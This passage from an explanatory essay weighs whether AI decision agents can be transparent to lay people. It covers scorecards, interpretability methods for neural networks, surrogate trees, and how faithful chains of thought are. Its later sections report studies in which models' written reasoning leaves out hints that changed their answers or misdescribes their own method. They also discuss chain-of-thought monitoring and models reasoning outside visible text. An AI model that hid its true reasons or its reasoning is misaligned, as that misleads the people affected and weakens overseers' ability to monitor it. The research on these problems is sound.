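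The scorecard also ranked borrowers very differently from the original equation. If a bank used the equation to make decisions and the scorecard to explain them, the explanations would be easy to read but would not reflect how the decisions were made. Using the scorecard for both would make the explanations accurate, but the bank would make more mistakes.

Lumadjeng and colleagues showed the simplified versions to 36 people, nearly all of them finance professionals or AI researchers. Between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given feature affected the prediction. This suggests that people can understand each step on its own, but it doesn't show that they could work out a whole decision, and the participants weren't lay people.

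Decision trees are hard to understand mainly when they are deep. If every question has two answers, a tree three questions deep has up to 8 leaves, and one ten questions deep has up to 1,024. An applicant can still follow her own path of ten comparisons, but she would need the rest of the tree to predict decisions about other people. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of the ordinary decision trees in its benchmark for this reason.

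Interactions make additive models harder to read. Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Weld and Bansal describe a 56-component model by Rich Caruana and colleagues that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia. One component combined age and cancer, because among patients with cancer the younger ones were at higher risk. To tell what a patient's age contributes to that part of the score, a reader must know whether she has cancer. Ten features have 45 possible pairs, so a model that allows every pair has many more components to explain. Scorecards usually avoid interactions.

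Even a single effect can be puzzling. In the pneumonia model, having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. The researchers concluded that asthma patients typically got prompt and aggressive treatment, which the model could not take into account. In the published seven-feature loan equation, a higher income raises the predicted risk of default when the other features are fixed. A clerk could explain either effect accurately and leave a lay person more confused about why the model works that way. But because the asthma effect was visible in the model, doctors could notice the problem and correct it by setting that term to zero.

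Readers can also misinterpret probabilities. In the Bayesian network, 60% of people with unstable work had missed a payment, and a reader could easily take this to mean that 60% of people who miss payments have unstable work. The correct figure is 40%. Weld and Bansal also cite research showing that people often judge a vivid, detailed scenario to be more likely than a general one that includes it. An applicant might think she is more likely to lose her job and then miss a payment than to miss a payment for any reason.

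Giving the numbers as counts of people, such as "60 of the 150 who missed a payment", probably makes the example easier to follow, but this soon stops being enough as networks grow. If ten yes-or-no facts all directly affect repayment, the agent may need a separate probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. Someone can state the steps of a small Bayesian network, but the reader studies of tables, trees, rules and weights don't show whether lay people can use such networks. The case for classifying them as transparent is therefore weaker than the case for a short scorecard.

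## Neural networks and learned policies

Somebody chose and named each quantity in the small Bayesian network, such as "unstable work", but training produces the quantities between input and output in a large neural network, and nobody names them. People who sort agents by technique therefore treat a neural network that chooses actions as the standard example of an opaque agent.

A policy is whatever an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Programmers wrote the kitchen robots' policies as plans, but an agent can also learn one. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, gets a numerical reward when things go well, and adjusts a network's weights to make the actions that led to rewards more likely. The trained network takes in a situation, such as the state of a video game, and outputs an action.

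### Why learned policies are hard to follow

Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains that researchers know exactly what arithmetic a trained network does, but not why that arithmetic produces the network's behaviour.

Neural networks are hard to understand partly because nobody chose their weights. A bank can trace the learned tree's 40% limit to its records of past borrowers. But the only explanation for any one of a network's billions of weights is that training adjusted all of them together in many small steps, which reduced the network's errors.

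Information also spreads over many units, called neurons, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that neurons share concepts when a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

A model's weights can also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses large weights between parts of a model that are never active together. These weights appear to have a function, but they are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or make it worse.

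Finally, many units work at the same time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. One group of units combines the last digits, 6 and 9, into a sum ending in 5. Another group estimates that the full sum is about 92. Together they make 95 the most likely answer. When the researchers suppressed the units for the final 6, the model answered 98, with only the last digit wrong.

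A lay person can follow parallel steps. A clerk, for example, can work out the lines of a scorecard in any order. Parallel steps become hard to follow when there are thousands of them and they affect each other, which fits Søgaard's view that size alone can make a network's inferences opaque.

An agent that acts repeatedly is even harder to explain. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that someone can know which inputs most influenced a move without knowing how the move serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent would deal with the consequences.

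### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Researchers mainly get steps out of a network by looking for them inside it or by building a simpler model that imitates it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known example of examining a language model's internal computation. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done something similar, or training might have linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin".

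A language model produces text one word or piece of a word at a time. An agent built on one acts by producing text, so explaining how the model picks each word is part of explaining how the agent picks an action.

The method has four stages:

1. Train a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons. Training minimises the reconstruction error, ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active features. Here *y* is what the neurons output and *ŷ* is the features' imitation of it. Because of the penalty, only a few features are active at once, and many of them correspond to a concept that people recognise. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million.
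2. Run the model on the prompt and see which features are active. Researchers label a feature by reading other texts that activate it, so one that responds to mentions of Texas becomes a "Texas" feature.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the earlier feature's activity and *w* is the weight between the two. If *a* is 4 and *w* is 0.5, the contribution is 2.
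4. Remove the features and connections that matter least, and group similar features together.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced the model's output on one prompt. A circuit is a set of connected features that does a particular job.

In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. Together, these two groups make the model more likely to answer "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

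After settling on the labels, the researchers tested the graph by changing the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" ones, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group of features that favours naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

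"Texas" is a good candidate for a step because it means something in the task, and changing it changes the answer in the way one would expect from its label. It is less clear whether anyone can state the procedure that leads from Dallas to Texas. The graph shows one group of features activating another, and there may be no further procedure to describe, as when a person simply remembers which state Dallas is in.

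### How much the graphs leave out

The step condition requires the steps to cover the whole route from input to decision. Lindsey and colleagues chose to present cases where their method worked, and they estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons in an 18-layer model with features, the most likely next word stayed the same for about half of a varied set of prompts. The share might be higher for ordinary text, because the set left out words that the model could predict very easily. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, the features' normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

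To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing amounts back in as "error nodes". This makes the output match the original exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. On one disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. This failure is worrying because people may most want an explanation when an input is unusual.

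Making a graph small enough to read leaves out more. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph, with 1 as the maximum. For a prompt that asked for an acronym, the scores were:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A lay person might follow a graph of 27 nodes if someone grouped and labelled them, but the graph leaves out a large part of what produced the acronym.

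The graphs also do not explain why a part of the model called attention moves particular information from one word's position to another's. They show only what it moved. When the model picked 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option as correct.

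Even a complete graph could be wrong about the model, because the features might produce the same outputs in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to the original and to the version built from features. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more over further layers. The swap from Texas to California is strong evidence for that particular step because the researchers made it in the original model and checked the final answer.

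### Reading single neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argues that most neurons are readable by themselves. If neurons were readable by themselves, researchers wouldn't need to build features that only approximate them. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early evidence for superposition and now thinks that researchers, himself included, misread it.

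One of his arguments concerns an older image-recognition network, InceptionV1, whose last layer contained almost no neurons that people could interpret. When he trained it with later design improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The original neurons may therefore have been hard to interpret because the network was badly designed, rather than because it had too few of them.

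For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. From preliminary checks on the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the percentage is not precise. What counts as one job is also partly a matter of choice. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which he treats as offshoots of the same job.

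Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Facts depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

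*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested the quality of written descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a passage about Colorado, for example, is easy to tell from random text. In a harder test, replacing a removed neuron's activity with activity simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

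They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that this result came from one model and left out a part of that model that is always active. With that part included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. The group tested 23 models to find how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per word or word piece rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

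The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one job, there could still be far too many for anyone to follow. Explaining one narrow behavior takes fewer neurons, though. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons almost fully accounted for a model's choice between a singular and a plural verb when the others were held at their average activity.

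They also repeated the Dallas experiment on single neurons in a Llama model. Their program found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups as before, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing any group except one altered the model's top answer. This is good evidence that the intermediate step isn't an artefact of one model or one method. But the explanation doesn't cover the other 234 neurons, and Arora and colleagues say that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

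### Steps that only specialists can find

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from an attribution graph, and longer to check it. A loan applicant couldn't do this herself, but that alone may not make the network opaque to her.

However, the understanding condition only requires a lay person to understand the steps, not to find them. MYCIN's programmers translated its rules into English, and specialists could do the same for a network's steps. A lay person can follow the explanation that the model identified the state as Texas and then gave its capital.

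This reply works for a single, well-understood answer, but the short explanation leaves out the direct route from Dallas to Austin. Someone who heard it might wrongly expect that the model could not answer without "Texas". The experiments on the model are evidence that the steps are real, but they do not measure whether hearing about the steps improves a lay person's predictions.

Suppose specialists found an "unstable work" feature in a bank's large network and confirmed that suppressing it would turn one applicant's refusal into an approval. She could then object that her work was stable, which is the kind of challenge the classification is meant to make possible. But a bank has to explain all its refusals. If the method succeeded only as often as it did for Lindsey and colleagues, about three in four refused applicants would get no satisfactory explanation, which is too many to call the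 network transparent.

Specialists can also use what they find on other people's behalf. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an auditor used single neurons to help find hidden behaviours that a model had acquired through further training. An audit like this might protect applicants, which is a good reason to do it, but it doesn't meet the understanding condition because the applicants still wouldn't need to understand the network.

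Methods for interpreting neural networks are still changing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes a way to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term focus on breaking networks down completely, towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. A complete breakdown of a large network into steps therefore doesn't seem close.

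### Fitting a tree to a policy

The other approach leaves the network closed and builds a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate makes the same choice as the agent:

fidelity = (number of cases where both choose the same) / (number of cases)

Suppose a bank's neural network approves 900 applications and refuses 100. A small decision tree, used as a surrogate to explain the network, approves 40 of the applications the network refused and refuses 10 that it approved. The tree agrees with the network on 950 of the 1,000 applications, so its fidelity is 95%. But its fidelity is only 60% for the applicants the network refused, who are the most likely to want an explanation. A surrogate that approved everyone would have a fidelity of 90% but would not explain any of the refusals.

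Small differences between a decision tree and the network it imitates add up when an agent acts repeatedly. If the tree matches a game-playing network on 99% of moves, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it differs at least once in 100 moves is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One different move can lead to a position that the network would never have reached, and the tree's training data may contain no useful examples for it.

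Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama designed a method called VIPER in 2018 to deal with this problem:

1. Let the network play, record its action in each situation, and fit a decision tree to the records.
2. Let the tree play. For every situation it gets into, record what the network would have done there.
3. Add these records to the earlier ones and fit a new tree, giving more weight to situations where a bad action would be costly.
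4. Repeat the second and third stages, and keep the tree that plays best.

The weight in the third stage is the difference between the expected reward for the network's policy and the expected reward after the worst available action. In a table-tennis game, the paddle's position hardly matters while the ball is far away, so those moments get little weight. Moments when the ball is about to arrive get more, because a wrong move then loses the point. A tree trained this way may have lower fidelity than one trained with equal weight on every move, yet play better.

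VIPER's main purpose was to produce policies that a computer could check for safety, which is much easier with decision trees than with neural networks. A tree that a computer can check may still be too big for a lay person to understand, like the one VIPER produced for the video game Pong, which had hundreds of nodes. The inputs matter too, because a tree that tested the brightness of individual pixels would mean little to a player.

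Baier and colleagues list other ways to summarise a learned policy, including symbolic rules, diagrams of the states an agent moves between, and demonstrations of what it does in selected situations.

### Describing behaviour through goals

An observer can learn from a decision tree that a cooking robot turns left when it is holding soup, but not that it is taking the soup to the counter. *Intentional policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents by the goals they seem to pursue, using only records of what an agent did and what happened next.

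First, a person chooses plain statements to describe situations and gives each an exact meaning. For example, "near the delivery area" might mean that the robot is within two squares of it. The program then counts how often the agent takes each action in each kind of situation, *P*(*a* | *s*), and how often each action in that situation leads to each new one, *P*(*s*′ | *a*, *s*). These two sets of probabilities make up the policy graph.

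Next, the person suggests a desire, meaning something the agent might be trying to achieve, such as delivering soup. The program uses the graph to calculate how likely the agent is to fulfil the desire from each situation. If the probability is above a threshold the person chooses, the method attributes an intention to the agent.

For example, suppose an agent holding soup goes to the counter 90% of the time and, once there, delivers the soup 95% of the time. If it never delivers the soup any other way, the probability of delivery is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. An agent holding a raw onion might have only a 40% probability of delivering soup. With a threshold of 50%, the method would attribute the intention to deliver soup in the first situation but not the second.

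Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure interpretability, which depends on how much of the agent's behaviour the attributed intentions cover, and reliability, which depends on how likely the agent is to fulfil them. There is a trade-off between the two. If the threshold in this example rose to 90%, the agent holding soup would no longer count as intending to deliver it. The graph would then explain less of the agent's behaviour, but the remaining intentions would be more reliable. If much of the behaviour remains unexplained, the person can suggest further desires and see whether they cover more of it.

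These measures are more informative than fidelity because they separate how much an explanation covers from how often it is right, but they can't confirm that an agent has a particular desire. An agent might go to the counter because training rewarded it for standing there, and deliver soup only as a side effect. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe the desires as hypotheses and warn about people reading human motives into a machine.

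The method has been applied to agents in the cooking game Overcooked and to records of human drivers. It works on the drivers without any information about their brains, so its graphs evidently describe what an agent tends to do rather than how it decides.

### Whose steps they are

The main objection to surrogates is that they show their own steps rather than the agent's. If a decision tree rejects an applicant because of her debts, the network may have rejected her for another reason, even if the two agree in 99% of cases. The two-part test requires an explanation to report the agent's own steps, so a surrogate can't make an agent transparent.

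It is reasonable to use surrogates for prediction, since people often only need to know what an agent will do. A driver near a self-driving car wants to know whether it will stop, and a goal-based description might be all she needs. But a false explanation can also improve predictions, as in the example of the bank that actually decided by postcode, and an applicant who relies on one may contest the wrong fact.

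Attribution graphs also come from a kind of surrogate, since their features only approximate the model's neurons. Rejecting every explanation based on an imitation would therefore mean rejecting the Texas step too, but Lindsey and colleagues went back to the original model and changed the step there. A tree could similarly provide hypotheses to test on the original network. If the tree points to debts, a tester can change the applicant's debts and run the network again. This would show whether debts affect the network's output, but not that the network compares them with the tree's limit, or that it has any step corresponding to the tree's question.

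The strongest reply is that developers can replace the network with the tree if the tree makes decisions about as well. The tree's steps are then the agent's own. Baier and colleagues also mention methods that learn a readable program as the policy from the start. The tree would still have to be small enough for a lay person to use. A tree with hundreds of nodes is probably too large, and cutting it down could make its decisions worse.

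## Language-model agents that write out their reasoning

A bank could also use an agent built on a large language model to decide on loans. The model is a neural network with billions of weights, so anyone who classifies agents by technique would call this one opaque. But before deciding, the agent might write that the applicant's debt payments are a third of her income, that she can afford them, that she has never defaulted, and that it will therefore approve the loan. The applicant can read this text, called a chain of thought, without a specialist's help, and each sentence looks like a step in the agent's reasoning.

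The agent is transparent only if these sentences describe what actually led to the decision and if reading them improves her understanding of it.

### How a chain of thought is produced

A language model writes its chain of thought in the same way as any other text. To choose each word or piece of a word, the network processes the question and everything written so far, and outputs a probability for each possible continuation. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, express this in two lines:

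- *c* ~ *M*(· | *x*)
- *ŷ* ~ *M*(· | *x*, *c*)

The model first produces a chain of thought from the question, then uses both to produce an answer.

The written reasoning can influence the answer because it is part of the input the model uses to produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes out Pythagoras' theorem, works out that the third side is 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Once it has written "13", it can use that number without calculating it again. The network can do only a limited amount of calculation before each piece of text, so writing down intermediate results lets it solve longer problems.

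However, the second line also includes the question, so the model can reach the answer without using what it wrote, much as one connection in the Dallas example led straight to Austin. A chain of thought may therefore be a calculation that the model relies on, an account that accompanies a decision made some other way, or a mixture of both.

Developers first got chains of thought by asking models to think step by step. They now train "reasoning models" to write long ones, largely through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. This training favours text that helps the model answer correctly, whether or not a person can follow it.

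### Hints that the text leaves out

One way to check a chain of thought is to change the model's answer on purpose and see whether the text mentions the cause. Chen, Benton and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the design and repeats it with other models:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
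2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it.

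Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions on academic subjects. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and model size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered a lot:

| What the hint claimed | Share of chains that acknowledged it |
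|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert favoured this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers phrase the hints and judge the text. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests the difference probably comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly updates to the model. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%. In both studies, chains of thought often left out something that changed the answer, but neither study gives a rate that would apply to a bank's agent.

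Something like the expert hint could easily occur at a bank. Suppose a loan officer adds a note that he has doubts about an applicant, and the agent refuses her loan when it would otherwise have approved it. The agent might then give a sensible explanation based on her debts and never mention the officer's note. She would dispute the debts, and the bank would have no reason to look at the note.

Users might not see the chain of thought at all, because companies often show only the final answer. Using a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If a bank wrote its refusal letters from such answers, the letters could omit a reason stated in the chain of thought the bank had on file.

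### Correct answers from incorrect steps

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to make a model interpretable. They say a faithful chain must be sound and disclose everything relevant to the answer, and the answer must depend on it. They don't require the chain to match the network's calculations one for one.

Some of the evidence involves no hints. A model working on the triangle problem may wrongly write that the third side is 16 cm, then add 13 cm to the other two sides without comment. Someone who followed the written steps would get 5 + 12 + 16 = 33 cm, but the model gives the correct answer of 30 cm, so it must have corrected the error somewhere other than in the text. On hard competition problems, models have also written nonsensical simplifications and still reached the right result.

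A model's description of its own method can also be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

To find out how often researchers overlook these problems, Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. They estimate that 244 of the papers treated chains of thought as a way to make a model interpretable, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine and 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. They recommend keeping chains of thought for communication and finding errors, but checking them against the model's internal workings before relying on them as explanations.

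### Leaving something out and making something up

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint experiments can't distinguish a false account from an incomplete one. A network's calculations are spread over many units, so any short text about them must leave some of them out. If an agent writes truthfully about an applicant's debts but doesn't mention the officer's note, its account is incomplete, but the debts may still have affected the decision.

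They tested three fairly small models, starting with chains of thought that the hint test had classed as unfaithful. In one check, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had evidently contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. They also found that hints could affect the answer partly through text that never mentioned the hints. For example, the officer's note might lead the agent to write more about debts, and those sentences might then lead to the refusal.

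In another experiment, they produced many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of chains that led to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If 2 chains out of 10 mention the hint, the chance is 20% with one chain and 1 − 56/252, or 78%, with five.

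When the hint came from a professor, this measure reached nearly 90% at 16 chains for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. It barely rose for hints in attached data or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness to the professor's hint was incompleteness.

That conclusion seems too favorable, because the measure rises with *k* whenever any of the chains mention the hint. If each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains would still be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A loan applicant normally gets one explanation, and so would have only a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

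Still, Zaman and Srivastava are right that an unmentioned hint doesn't make the rest of the text false. This matters to a developer who wants to know whether chains of thought contain any useful evidence. It matters less for the step condition, because an account that omits a decisive hint doesn't include every step that led to the decision, even if all of it is true.

### Which sentences change the answer

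In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence of a model's written reasoning affects the result. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one chain of thought that led to the right answer and one that led to a wrong answer. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences.

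To test a sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. In the second set, the model usually wrote something else in its place, and the researchers kept only the continuations where the replacement had a different meaning. They then compared the final answers:

importance = *D*ₖₗ[*p*(answer without the sentence) ‖ *p*(answer with it)]

*D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. Suppose a loan agent refuses an applicant in 30% of continuations without a certain sentence and in 80% with it. The importance of that sentence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. A sentence that raises the refusal rate only from 78% to 80% has an importance of about 0.001.

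Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or reconsidered something influenced the answer most. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but generally mattered less, probably because an earlier plan had already determined which calculations would follow.

One problem asked how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in binary. Base 16 counts in sixteens instead of tens. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13, the model started converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of getting the right answer, 19, rose sharply. It later noticed that its two results disagreed and worked out why.

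An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, would not have shown that sentence 13 was important. That sentence states a plan, and a plan can't help until the model has had time to carry it out.

The experiment is good evidence that some written sentences are real steps, at least in the sense that replacing them changes the result. But Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary. A second method, which blocked the model's access to one sentence at a time, agreed only weakly with the first (an average correlation of 0.20). The researchers also chose problems that were difficult for the model, where it probably relied most on its written work. The written reasoning might matter less in a much easier task, such as a loan decision based on three facts.

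A sentence can also affect the answer without correctly describing what the network is doing. For example, "Let me check that again" may matter because it leads to more calculation, but it doesn't explain the final decision.

### What readers get from the text

*Thought Anchors* needed thousands of continuations to find the sentences that mattered. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can find such sentences by reading. The study recruited 80 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree and English as their first language, and offered bonuses for good scores.

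The texts came from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which had solved 15 simple mathematics problems. Each of the 50 questions showed part of a chain of thought and marked one sentence as the target. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change the target if removed. The researchers had found the answer by removing each sentence in turn and having the model write the target again.

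In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started to discuss what it should find first. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint instead.

Participants got 29% of the answers right, when guessing would have got 25% right. Their education and experience with AI made no clear difference. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

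This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a chain of thought as a series of reasons, each leading to the next. But the test may have been harder than a fair test of understanding. The length of a sprint also appears in the question, so the model could repeat it even without the sentence that first restated it. A person might reasonably say that the target depends on that information and still get the answer wrong. Participants also didn't have to predict what the model would do with a new problem, and there was no comparison group without the text, so the study doesn't measure how much the text helped people understand the model.

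Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people to rate reasoning texts. They showed five examples to each of four groups of 25 people. Each example had a question about which events happened at the same time, a list of facts, an answer and some reasoning. The first group read DeepSeek-R1's original chains of thought. The second read summaries of those chains and the third read explanations of them, both written by another model, GPT-4o-mini. The fourth read short correct solutions that a program had put together from the relevant facts.

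| Rating from 1 to 5 | Original chain | Summary | Explanation | Program's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps in the reasoning | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The task was mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| I was frustrated, stressed or annoyed | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People found the original chains the hardest to follow and by far the most tiring. But when the researchers trained four small models on the different texts, three of the four were most accurate after training on the original chains.

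Readers could be given a summary instead, but a good rating for a summary isn't evidence that it is faithful to the model's actual reasoning. GPT-4o-mini had only the text to work from and no access to DeepSeek-R1's internal computation. If the original chain left out the officer's note, a summary of it would too, and its clarity might make the applicant more confident in the wrong reason. Such ratings are also weak evidence of understanding, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth.

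Nobody in either study had to find a mistake or work out what would have changed a decision. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect reading raw chains of thought to help much, though short, accurate ones might.

### More of the reasoning happens outside the text

Most of the recent research on chains of thought concerns monitoring, in which a person or another AI system checks an agent's reasoning for signs that it may do harm. A chain of thought can be useful for this without being a complete explanation, because one revealing sentence may be enough. An applicant who has been turned down, however, needs the reasons for that decision. Monitoring and explanation both become harder if less of the reasoning appears in the text.

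*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring an agent's written reasoning a promising but fragile opportunity, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Early results were fairly encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models could generally, though not perfectly, be monitored this way, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. In practical settings, monitors that read the reasoning also did better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions.

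In September 2026 a debate began over OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, according to safety researchers, the model seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He had also co-written the 2025 paper, which asked developers to test for this problem and report what they found. A European Union code of practice now calls for such reports to be sent to the EU's AI Office.

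One possible cause is the model's design. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. Such a network passes information through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next piece of text, so it can do more calculation without writing anything down.

Two months after the debate began, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) used two indirect measures to study what makes monitoring harder. One was how well a model can solve problems without a chain of thought. A model that does this well has less need to write its reasoning down. The other was how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains. With more control, the text it produces may be a less reliable sign of how it reached its answer.

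One study found that models which predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought. Prediction is usually measured by perplexity, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

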